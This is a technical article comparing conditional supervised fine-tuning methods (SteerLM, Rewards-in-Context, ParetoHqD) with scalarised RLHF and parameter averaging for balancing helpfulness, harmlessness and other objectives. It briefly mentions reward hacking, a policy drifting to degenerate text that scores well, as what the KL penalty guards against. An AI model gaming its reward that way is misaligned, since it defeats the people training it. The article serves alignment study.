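# Conditional supervised fine-tuning and RLHF compared for steering language models toward several objectives

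## Several objectives, reward scores and trade-off fronts

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model toward several goals that can conflict, most often helpfulness (the answer does what the user asked) and harmlessness (the answer neither causes nor assists harm). The prompt "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" creates a mild conflict between the two. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a model that takes the relative importance of the two goals as part of its input, and they show its answers to this prompt at three settings. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, turkeys, elk and bear, and called hunting a fun way to spend time outdoors. At equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives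 a starker example, in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. Of two replies, the more complete and better structured one ranks higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness.

There are two main ways to let users adjust how a model balances several objectives. Conditional supervised fine-tuning (conditional SFT) adds the scores a response earned to its training prompt and trains the model to imitate the response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the model write its own responses and trains it to raise a score, or a weighted sum of several. Published experiments disagree about which method gives users better trade-offs. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, found better trade-offs with conditional SFT, while Lee and colleagues found mostly worse ones on dialogue.

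### Imitating answers and raising their scores

The word *policy* stands for the language model as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A response $y$ is a sequence of tokens (word pieces) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and the policy $\pi$ gives it the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_i \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before the $i$-th. Both methods do nothing except change these probabilities.

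Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with ready-made responses and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big].$$

If the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the two tokens of a response, that response adds ln 2 + ln 4, about 2.08, to the loss. The contribution reaches zero only when the policy is certain to produce that response. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the response, so preferences can enter only through the choice of data or, in conditional SFT, through the scores in the prompt.

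Those scores come from a reward model, a separate network that maps a prompt and a response to one number, $r(x,y)$, for one objective. The usual recipe collects pairs of responses in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of two points then stands for a predicted 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. Only gaps enter the loss, so adding ten to every score for a given prompt would change nothing. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and a point of helpfulness has no natural exchange rate with a point of harmlessness. (Some scorers have a different origin. The humour reward in both papers is the output of a classifier that separates humorous text from the rest.)

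RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which RLHF starts, normally the product of SFT. The log-ratio averaged over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Both Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues list 0.2 for their RLHF runs. At that value, a response that the policy makes ten times as likely as the reference model does loses 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46 reward points. The penalty grows without limit as the reference model's probability for a response approaches zero. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning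 for LLM Post-Training*, describe the penalty as a guard against reward hacking, in which the policy drifts to degenerate text that scores well.

Most RLHF work optimises this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy and raises the probability of each token if the result was better than a learned estimate of the expected reward, or lowers it if the result was worse. PPO's own objective, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clips the ratio of new to old token probabilities, so that moving the ratio beyond a narrow band around one does not improve the objective further.

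Wang and colleagues derive a common form for SFT and RLHF, in which each training step moves the model's parameters along the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, multiplied by a coefficient. For SFT, $y$ comes from the dataset and the coefficient is 1 on every token. For RLHF, before the refinements that PPO adds, $y$ comes from the policy itself and the coefficient is the bracket in the objective above (reward minus KL penalty). So SFT makes the dataset's responses more likely, while RLHF makes the model's own responses more or less likely depending on the sign and size of their coefficient. Any explanation of why the two methods reach different trade-offs has to start from these differences in the source and weighting of responses.

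### Drawing a trade-off front

With $N$ objectives there are $N$ reward models, which give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward vector $\mathbf{r}(x,y) = (r_1, \dots, r_N)$. Averaging this vector over prompts and the policy's responses gives one vector per policy, $\mathbf{J}(\pi)$. A weight vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_N)$, with non-negative entries that sum to one, sets how much each objective counts, and scalarised RLHF trains one policy per weight vector to raise $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$. With weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, a one-point gain in harmlessness counts four times as much as a one-point gain in helpfulness, with each measured in its own reward model's units.

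One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if its average reward is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A policy with averages (3, 3) dominates one with (2, 3). Neither (3, 3) nor (4, 1) dominates the other, so choosing between them requires a preference about how to trade one objective against the other. The trade-off front, or Pareto front, is the set of attainable average reward vectors that no other attainable vector dominates.

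Researchers plot an empirical front for each method, because nobody can compute the front over all policies that a seven-billion-parameter network could represent. They generate responses to the same held-out prompts at each of a grid of settings (weight vectors for RLHF, target scores for conditional SFT), average each reward separately, and plot one point per setting. Yang and colleagues use 2,000 test prompts, and Lee and colleagues use eleven weight vectors from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The method whose curve lies further toward high scores on both axes has done better.

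Such plots need careful reading. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the curve for scalarised RLHF has only five points because each one requires a full training run, while the conditional model needs only a new prompt for each point and is evaluated in steps of 0.1. Because the scores are averages, a policy that refuses half of the prompts and answers the rest in full can land on the same point as one that answers every prompt cautiously. The axes show reward-model scores, which are a proxy for human judgement and, in most of these plots, the same scores that the methods trained on.

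### Hypervolume

When two curves cross, or when there are too many to compare by eye, researchers reduce each front to a single number, most commonly the hypervolume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines this as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a fixed reference point. That definition assumes lower values are better. For rewards, where higher values are better, the direction is reversed and the reference point lies below all the points on the front. The hypervolume is then the size of the union of the boxes that stretch from the reference point to each point on the front.

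Suppose three settings of a method give average harmlessness and helpfulness of (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1), and the reference point is (0, 0). The three boxes have areas of 4, 9 and 4, but they overlap. Slicing the union along the harmlessness axis avoids counting anything twice:

- from 0 to 1 the region is 4 high, which gives 4;
- from 1 to 3 it is 3 high, which gives 6;
- from 3 to 4 it is 1 high, which gives 1.

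The hypervolume is 11. A fourth setting at (2, 2) would add nothing, since (3, 3) dominates it. Dropping the middle setting would cut the hypervolume to 7 without any change to the method, so a front with few points tends to score lower.

If one set of points dominates another, it always has the higher hypervolume, a useful property that *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) calls strict Pareto-compliance. Where neither set dominates, the reference point can decide which one scores higher. Suppose a second method ignores its setting and lands on (3.5, 3.2) every time. Measured from (0, 0), it scores 11.2 and narrowly beats the first method. Measured from (−1, −1), it scores 18.9 and loses to the first method's 20, because a more distant reference point increases the contribution of the extreme settings. Lee and colleagues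 place their reference point a little below the worst value that any compared method reached on each objective. This is sensible within one experiment, but it means that adding a bad baseline can change every hypervolume in the table, and that hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable.

### How strongly two reward models conflict

The possible length of a trade-off front depends first on the pair of reward models, and then on the training method. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance with ordinary text tasks and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. A reward model trained on one dataset did much worse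 than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would have scored at chance, so a result far below chance means that the model had learned something close to the opposite ranking.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict partly because each is scored separately. Bai and colleagues also trained reward models on both datasets combined, and these learned to favour help where it is appropriate and a polite refusal where the request is harmful. Larger models did better on both at once. But such a reward model returns a single score with the balance between the two qualities already built in. Adjusting that balance requires separate scores, which bring back the conflict.

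Lee and colleagues measured the conflict directly by taking responses from an SFT model not optimised for either objective and scoring them with both reward models of a pair. They computed the share of response pairs that both models put in the same order, where 50% is chance, and Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. HH-RLHF is the dialogue dataset of Bai and colleagues, BeaverTails is a dialogue dataset with mostly harmful prompts, and TL;DR is a set of Reddit posts to summarise.

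| Dataset | Pair of reward models | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless, helpful | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | harmless, helpful | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | humour, helpful | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | humour, helpful | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| TL;DR | summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| TL;DR | summary quality (second scorer), faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

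The dialogue figures make sense given what the scorers reward. The helpfulness model favours thorough, detailed answers, but a refusal is about the safest possible reply and also about the least detailed. The humour classifier favours short, casual replies. In summarisation, the two objectives are to state the main point well and to add nothing that is not in the post, and a summary can easily do both.

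A weak conflict between two objectives leaves a short trade-off front because some responses score well on both. Suppose two scorers rank 100 candidate responses to one prompt. If their rankings are exactly opposite, no response is in the top ten of both, and swapping one response for another that the first scorer ranks higher always lowers the second score. If the rankings are unrelated, one response on average will be in both top tens, and among a thousand candidates about ten will be in the top hundred of both. A policy that can concentrate on such responses gets nearly the best of both scores at once, so changing the weights has little effect. If the rankings are identical, the front shrinks to a point.

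The summarisation experiments support this. On summary quality against faithfulness, many points in Lee and colleagues' sweep scored lower on both rewards than other points in the same sweep. With the second quality scorer, their single model gave nearly identical responses at every setting, and its front collapsed to one point. Scalarised RLHF, which trains a separate policy for each weight vector, spread out only slightly, so the single model's failure to follow its instructions does not fully explain the collapse. Still, the correlation is a rough guide. The two summarisation pairs have almost the same correlation (−0.191 and −0.185) but behaved differently. The correlation also describes responses from before any reward training, whereas a front depends on the best responses a trained policy can reach.

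Yang and colleagues compared conditional SFT with RLHF on four pairs of text rewards, two of which are these same summarisation pairs. On those two, a method can win by scoring higher on both rewards at once. That is a real advantage, but it is little evidence of how well the method trades one objective for the other.

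## How conditional supervised fine-tuning works

Conditional SFT uses the ordinary supervised loss, with the response's scores $\mathbf{r}(x,y)$ added to the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi\big(y_i \mid x,\, \mathbf{r}(x,y),\, y_{<i}\big)\Big].$$

Every token gets a coefficient of 1 in good and bad responses alike, but the model learns a bad response as the continuation of a prompt with low scores. After training, the user or developer writes high scores into the prompt and samples a response.

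A decomposition in *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) makes the difference from ordinary SFT clear. If $c$ stands for the scores a response earns, then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid c, x).$$

An ordinary SFT model produces answers at each score level in the same proportions as its training data. Suppose a fifth of the answers in a dataset are excellent and the rest mediocre. An ordinary model that fits this data well gives an excellent answer about one time in five, while a conditional model that fits it equally well gives one whenever the prompt specifies excellent scores. The loss doesn't train either model to write better answers than the best ones in the data.

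### Origins in reinforcement learning

The idea comes from work on games and simulated robots. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) trained agents to imitate both good and bad recorded actions. They gave the policy an extra input, which was either the total reward that followed the action or how far that total exceeded an estimate of the expected total. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treated an episode as a sequence and conditioned each action on the reward still to come in the episode. To get good behaviour from either system, the user asked for a high total reward.

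*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to text by sorting a language model's own samples into quantiles by reward, putting a token for the quantile in front of each sample, and training on the result. It then sampled again with the token for the top quantile. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, moved the conditioning into pretraining, with a tag marking whether the next stretch of text scored above or below a threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) wrote the reward score itself into the prompt, after shifting the scores to average zero. It also tried two alternatives that, like this method, avoid sampling during training: dropping low-reward examples, and weighting each example's loss by its reward.

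All five systems conditioned on a single quantity. When a prompt includes several scores, someone has to choose which combination to request, and some combinations may not appear in the training data.

### SteerLM

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts ratings for seven attributes into the prompt. It starts with Open Assistant, a dataset of 48,800 conversations in which volunteers rated each response on 13 attributes from 0 to 1. It keeps quality, toxicity, humour, creativity, violence, helpfulness and inappropriateness, and converts each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. Training then takes four steps.

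The first step trains an attribute prediction model, which plays the part of the reward models. It is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and writes out the attribute values as text. With $v_t$ for the tokens of that text, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log P_\theta(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t})\Big].$$

In the second step, this model labels the training data, always choosing the value it predicts is most likely for each attribute. It labels the 348,600 conversations of HH-RLHF, which came without attribute ratings, and its labels replace the human ratings in Open Assistant, so one standard applies to all the data. Dong and colleagues discarded the human ratings because volunteers make mistakes and some are stricter than others.

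The third step is the conditional SFT itself. The training text has the same parts as in the first step, with the response and the attribute string in swapped positions, so that the model now reads the scores and learns to write the response. At use, the model sees something like this:

```
How can I get more done when I work from home?
quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0
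```

These are the values Dong and colleagues used in their evaluations, with quality and helpfulness at the maximum and everything else at zero.

The fourth step adds responses that the model writes itself. Dong and colleagues listed every combination of attribute values in the training data, kept those with quality 9, and drew from them at random to build new prompts. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the attribute prediction model scored them. A second round of conditional SFT followed, with each response labeled with the scores it had received, so a response prompted for quality 9 but scored 6 became a correct example of quality 6. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes this step as optional, and SteerLM as essentially one very large fine-tuning run on existing responses.

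An ablation measured how much each part contributes. GPT-4 graded each version's answers to 80 test prompts, and Dong and colleagues report the total scores as percentages of ChatGPT 3.5's. Fine-tuning on all of Open Assistant without labels reached 79.7%. Adding the human ratings to the prompts raised this to 96.2%. This large gain fits the mixture argument, since the unlabelled data contained both good and bad answers. Using a subset of 3,400 top-quality examples gave 98.1%, and using predicted labels gave 102.7%. Further datasets added one point, and the model's own samples added half a point. That last gain is larger than the 0.2-point variation between repeated gradings of the same answers, but the repeats don't capture variation between training runs. The ablation also tested only the high-quality setting, so it doesn't measure how well the model trades one attribute for another.

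Later versions changed the scorer more than the procedure. *HelpSteer* (2023) used a scale from 0 to 4, predicted nine attributes, and replaced the language model that wrote out the labels with another kind of predictor. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method does not force responses to have the requested attributes, a gap that all conditional SFT shares.

### Rewards-in-Context

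Yang and colleagues designed Rewards-in-Context (RiC) to handle trade-offs between objectives. It has an offline training stage, an online training stage, and a rule for converting the weights a user gives each objective into target scores.

The offline stage begins by scoring every response in the dataset with all $N$ reward models. Since the scorers use different scales, RiC shifts and rescales each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the dataset. A normalised score of 1.4 therefore means 1.4 standard deviations above the average response. RiC rounds the scores to one decimal place and writes them after the prompt, each behind a short marker that identifies the reward. With readable names for the markers, a training prompt might look like this:

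```
What are some animals i can hunt for fun?
harmless: -0.6   helpful: 1.4
```

Training then minimizes the loss given at the start of this section. In the text experiments, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B for 20,000 steps of eight examples each, without filtering out bad responses.

RiC normalises scores with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole dataset, which assumes that scores are comparable between prompts. But a reward model's loss fixes only the gaps between responses to the same prompt. If a scorer happens to give higher values to every answer about cooking, the label "1.4" partly indicates that the topic is cooking.

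The online stage addresses a shortage of examples. In HH-RLHF, most responses have middling scores on both harmlessness and helpfulness, and few lie near the front, where users will want to be. RiC uses the model from the offline stage to produce more of them:

1. It draws 20,000 prompts from the training set and gives each a set of target scores near the front. All rewards but one get their maximum, and the remaining one gets a random value within its range.
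2. The model writes a response to each prompt.
3. The reward models score the responses, and a filter removes the weak ones.
4. The model trains for another 4,000 steps on the remaining responses, labelled with the scores they earned.

As in SteerLM, the scores a response receives replace the scores specified in the prompt. If the prompt specified 4.0 on harmlessness and 1.0 on helpfulness, and the response received 1.8 and 0.4, it is added to the training data with the labels 1.8 and 0.4. Yang and colleagues relate this to hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning technique that treats an attempt that missed its goal as a successful example of reaching the outcome it produced.

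The filter, called multi-objective rejection sampling, sets a threshold for each reward at its 0.7 quantile, the value that 70% of samples fall below. It keeps a response that is above the threshold on at least one reward. With two rewards, it keeps 30% of the pool if they rank responses identically, 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) if they are unrelated, and 60% if their rankings are exactly opposite, because the top 30% on each reward don't overlap. The filter therefore keeps the most responses when the objectives conflict most. It also keeps responses that barely clear the harmlessness threshold and are useless to the user, which are some distance from the Pareto front.

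RiC adds examples from the original dataset to stop the model from drifting. It adds half as many of these as new responses and applies the same filter to them. Yang and colleagues ran two rounds of the online stage for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair and for one of the summarisation pairs. They used only offline training for the other two text pairs, so in half of their text comparisons with RLHF, the RiC model never trained on its own samples.

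Yang and colleagues list three differences between their method and SteerLM. One is that SteerLM does not consider trade-offs between attributes or try to reach the Pareto front. That description is fair, since Dong and colleagues wanted one good assistant with adjustable traits.

SteerLM and RiC also differ in the form of their scores. SteerLM uses a few whole numbers for each attribute, which Yang and colleagues think may limit how well a model generalises to higher rewards. Its scale ends at 9, so users can't ask for a higher score, whereas a RiC prompt can contain a number above any in the training data. Experiments are needed to show whether the model then writes a better response.

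The remaining difference is how the methods choose targets when generating new responses. According to Yang and colleagues, SteerLM reuses the prompts and rewards of selected data, while RiC assigns targets closer to the Pareto front. The methods differ less than this suggests, because SteerLM also sets targets to the maximum, though only for quality and only in combinations that occur in the data. RiC sets the targets for all rewards but one to the maximum, even if no response in the data comes close.

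### From weights to target scores

A user who cares about harmlessness and helpfulness in the ratio of 7 to 3 has a weight vector, (0.7, 0.3), but the model expects target scores. The simplest conversion moves each target along its range in proportion to the weight:

$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}).$$

If both rewards range from −2 to 2, this gives targets of 0.7 × 4 − 2 = 0.8 and 0.3 × 4 − 2 = −0.8.

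Yang and colleagues derive an alternative from a small optimisation problem. Let $z_i$ be the score the model actually obtains on objective $i$, rescaled so that 0 is the bottom of the range and 1 the top. The best obtainable scores for a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$ solve

$$\max_{\mathbf{z}} \; \sum_i w_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big(\sum_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le 1, \qquad z_i \ge 0,$$

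with the further condition that an objective with a larger weight never gets a smaller $z_i$. The constraint stands in for the conflict between the rewards, and $p$ sets the assumed shape of the front. For two objectives and $p = 2$, the front is a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A larger $p$ makes it bulge further towards (1, 1), the point where both scores are at their maximum. (The full version has a separate scale factor for each objective, which Yang and colleagues set to one for finite $p$.)

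At the optimum, the gradient of the weighted sum is proportional to the gradient of the constraint, so $w_i$ is proportional to $z_i^{\,p-1}$, and $z_i$ to $w_i^{1/(p-1)}$. The optimum also lies on the boundary, where the $z_i^{\,p}$ sum to one. Together these give

$$z_i = \frac{w_i^{1/(p-1)}}{\Big(\sum_j w_j^{\,p/(p-1)}\Big)^{1/p}}.$$

Larger weights give larger values of $z_i$, so the ordering condition holds automatically.

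For $p = 2$, the formula divides the weight vector by its length. The vector (0.7, 0.3) has length √0.58, or about 0.762, so $\mathbf{z}$ is about (0.919, 0.394). Rescaling these values back to the range from −2 to 2 gives target scores of about 1.68 and −0.42.

When $p$ is infinite, the constraint says only that no $z_i$ may exceed one. The solution is then the maximum on every objective, whatever the weights, and the user has no control at all. Yang and colleagues therefore substitute a rule of their own. An objective whose weight is at least $1/N$ gets its maximum, and any other gets

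$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}).$$

For weights of (0.7, 0.3), the rule assigns 2 to harmlessness and 2 × 0.3 × 4 − 2 = 0.4 to helpfulness. It is still labeled $p = \infty$, but it no longer solves the original problem because the assumed front changes with the user's weights. The main experiments use this version.

| Weights | Linear | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
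| (1, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1.6, −1.6) | (1.98, −1.56) | (2, −1.2) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.8, −0.8) | (1.68, −0.42) | (2, 0.4) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.83, 0.83) | (2, 2) |

The bottom row shows the weakness of the linear rule. A user who values both objectives equally asks for a response in the middle of both ranges. An RLHF policy would be optimized to score higher than that, but a conditional SFT model has learned to match the scores in its prompt, so a request for mediocre scores should produce a mediocre response. Yang and colleagues did find worse fronts with the linear rule than with either alternative. The fronts for $p = 2$ and $p = \infty$ were nearly the same, even though the requests differ widely. That similarity doesn't show which of the two serves users better, because two rules can produce the same front while placing a given user at different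 points on it, and only one of them may give a user with weights of (0.7, 0.3) the balance that user wanted.

Both alternatives rest on assumptions about how the scores obtained depend on the scores requested. The derivation allows any increasing relation between the two, but the working version assumes a straight line from the bottom of the range to the top. Yang and colleagues tested single rewards and found that higher requests led to higher average scores, which supports an increasing relation. The evidence for a straight line is weaker. When Dong and colleagues varied SteerLM's toxicity setting on 100 provocative prompts, a separate toxicity classifier gave average scores of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104 at settings 0, 3, 6 and 9. More than half of the increase came in the first third of the scale. Humour changed more abruptly. When asked for a joke, the model said it knew none at humour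 settings of 6 or lower, but told one at 9.

The mapping also treats each obtained score as depending only on its own target. Yang and colleagues tested RiC on two pairs of rewards that rise and fall together, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.35, and found no clear front for either pair. They suggest that the model had learned the correlation and followed one target while ignoring the other. This is a natural result of imitation, because if responses that score high on one reward nearly always score high on the other, the data contain few examples of how to respond when the prompt asks for a high score on one and a low score on the other.

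A third assumption is that the extremes of the range are reachable. To keep a few outliers from setting the range, Yang and colleagues replaced the dataset's extremes with the largest and smallest of 50,000 draws from a normal distribution, about 4 and −4. With equal weights and $p = \infty$, the prompt therefore sets the target for both rewards at about 4 standard deviations above average. If the scores were normally distributed with roughly the correlation of −0.65 that Lee and colleagues measured on dialogue, the sum of two such scores would be more than nine standard deviations above its mean. No dataset contains such a response, so the model has to extrapolate. The targets are also the same for every user's request, so a question about bread and a request for help with fraud have the same target helpfulness score.

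With three or more objectives, the $p = \infty$ rule can turn different weights into the same targets, because every weight above $1/N$ leads to the same maximum. For example, weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) both set the first two targets to the maximum and the third to the minimum, so a user who moves between them sees no change. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects on these grounds that the rule cannot represent different trade-offs. The objection is too strong for two objectives, where weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2) share a harmlessness target of 2 but have helpfulness targets of 0.4 and −0.4.

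### Selecting data instead of writing scores

ParetoHqD, developed by Gu and colleagues, keeps the supervised loss but removes the scores from the prompt. It trains a separate model for each weight vector on a small set of responses that already have the desired balance. It is not conditional SFT by the definition used here, but it is a useful comparison because the user's preference affects training only through the choice of examples.

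ParetoHqD first selects the best data by scoring all responses and collecting those that no other response in the dataset dominates. If there are too few, it adds the responses that are undominated among the rest, and repeats until it has enough. With eleven weight vectors and 100 examples for each, Gu and colleagues aim for at least 550 responses rather than 1,100, reasoning that neighbouring weight vectors can share examples. A response to one prompt can dominate a response to another, so ParetoHqD relies on comparisons between prompts, as RiC does.

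It then represents each weight vector as a direction in the space of rewards. The direction is a ray that starts at $\mathbf{r}^{\max}$, the point with the highest score on every reward, and passes through

$$\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{r}^{\min} + \mathbf{w} \odot (\mathbf{r}^{\max} - \mathbf{r}^{\min}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. For weights of (0.7, 0.3) and ranges from −2 to 2, $\mathbf{W}$ is (0.8, −0.8), the same point that the linear rule gives as a target. ParetoHqD doesn't aim for this point, however, and uses it only to fix the angle of the ray. From (2, 2) the ray loses 2.8 points of helpfulness for every 1.2 points of harmlessness. A response with scores of (1.4, 0.6) lies exactly on it. The 100 selected responses closest to the ray become the training set for this weight vector.

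Picking the responses with the highest weighted sum would be simpler, but it mixes different kinds of response. At equal weights, an extremely cautious answer scoring (2, −2) and a balanced one scoring (0, 0) have the same weighted sum, but only the balanced one lies on the ray for equal weights. In the version published at AAAI in 2026, Gu and colleagues define the ends of the range as the highest and lowest scores in the entire dataset, so a single outlier can change the direction of every ray. RiC's simulated range avoids this problem.

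Training on 100 examples for 200 steps in batches of eight repeats each example sixteen times, which risks overfitting, so a second stage supplies new data. The three first-stage models closest to weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) each respond to 10,000 prompts, and the method again collects the best responses from each. Every model then trains on the 50 responses closest to its ray, taken from the pool that matches its most important objective. For example, the model for (0.7, 0.3) uses responses from the model for (1, 0). Because all the models share these three pools, adding weight vectors doesn't require generating more responses, though each one still adds a model to store.

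Gu and colleagues also compared versions of the first stage. They counted a response as collapsed if it repeated a short phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. After SFT on the full dataset, 35.7% of responses collapsed, compared with 18.6% for the base model. The rate was 6.7% after SFT on only the top examples by weighted sum, and 6.1% with examples chosen by direction. So nearly all of the reduction came from using a small set of high-scoring examples. Choosing examples by direction widened the front, which covered regions that selection by weighted sum missed.

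### Other labels in the prompt

In its supervised stage, Controllable Preference Optimization also puts labels in the prompt, but they are ratings such as "Helpfulness:5" or "Harmlessness:1". Many of the ratings come from GPT-4, which had scored the responses in an existing dataset from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and honesty. For harmlessness, Guo and colleagues built a set of 3,000 harmful instructions with four responses each and combined it with HH-RLHF. They added 60,000 ordinary conversations, for a total of 114,000 examples, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the full set for three passes.

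The method lets a user request ratings for some objectives and leave the rest open. The model should match the requested ratings as closely as possible and score as high as possible on the open objectives. The supervised loss trains the model only to match ratings, so Guo and colleagues use a second stage to maximise the open objectives, training on pairs of better and worse responses.

The supervised stage alone clearly improved safety. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated ordinary SFT 2.58 for harmlessness against prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and the conditional model 5.18. Helpfulness hardly changed (6.53 against 6.43), and honesty rose from 8.20 to 8.50. But the conditional model received a different label for each test, such as top helpfulness for the helpfulness test and top harmlessness for the harmlessness test, so no single setting of the model had to achieve all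 three scores.

Labels can also be written comments or concepts. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* replaces scores with written comments on a response, which GPT-3.5 provides in the dialogue experiments. *Steerable by Design* (2026) returns to conditioning in pretraining and derives the signal from the reply itself. When the model is used, the signal is computed from examples or a description of the desired concept. The paper also fine-tunes two comparison models on 361,018 conversations, one with a written instruction in the prompt and one with a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels. Comments and concepts can express things that no existing reward model measures. Neither has a fixed scale, though, so a user can't raise one by half a point, and drawing a trade-off front still requires a numerical score for every response.

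## How RLHF is extended to several objectives

RLHF maximizes a single reward, so using it for several objectives requires combining their rewards into one number, usually with a weighted sum. Nearly all the methods in this section start from this sum, but they differ in how many policies they train and how they give the model a user's weights.

### One training run per weight vector

Scalarised RLHF trains a separate policy for each weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ to solve

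$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

Apart from the weighted sum, this is the ordinary RLHF objective. The weights are fixed before training and never appear in the prompt, so a user who wants different weights needs a different model.

If we ignore the KL penalty, a policy that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, with all weights positive, must lie on the trade-off front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. Lee and colleagues therefore treat scalarised RLHF as the ideal that methods needing less compute try to match.

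The converse of this guarantee is false, because some policies that no other policy dominates are not optimal for any choice of weights. Suppose four policies have average rewards of (0, 4), (1, 3.5), (3, 3) and (4, 0). None dominates another, but a sweep of the weights in steps of 0.1 selects (3, 3) five times, (0, 4) and (4, 0) three times each, and (1, 3.5) never. Missing (1, 3.5) is a small loss, since a policy that picks between (0, 4) and (3, 3) with equal probability averages (1.5, 3.5), which is better. The repeated selections are more of a nuisance, because eleven training runs produce only three distinct trade-offs.

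The main objection is that each weight vector requires a full RLHF run and a stored model. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Lee and colleagues' eleven runs on BeaverTails took about 102 GPU hours, or a little over nine each. At that rate, three objectives would take more than 600 GPU hours. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) call separate training infeasible in practice because preferences vary between users and over time.

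### Combining a few trained policies

A less compute-intensive approach trains one policy, often called an expert, for each objective and combines the experts when a user supplies weights for the objectives. Two objectives require two training runs, regardless of the number of users.

*Rewarded Soups* (2023) averages the experts' parameters:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

The result is a single network that runs at normal speed. The method assumes that the experts are linearly connected, meaning that networks on the straight line between them also work well and their behaviour changes smoothly from one expert's to the other's. This is plausible only if the experts share an architecture and a starting point. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how the assumption can fail. In a self-attention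 layer, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, so flipping the sign of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But averaging a model equally with its flipped copy sets both matrices to zero. Fine-tuning from a common starting point makes such an extreme mismatch unlikely, but the paper also proves that, under a KL penalty, there are cases where no average of the experts' parameters gives the best policy for the weighted sum.

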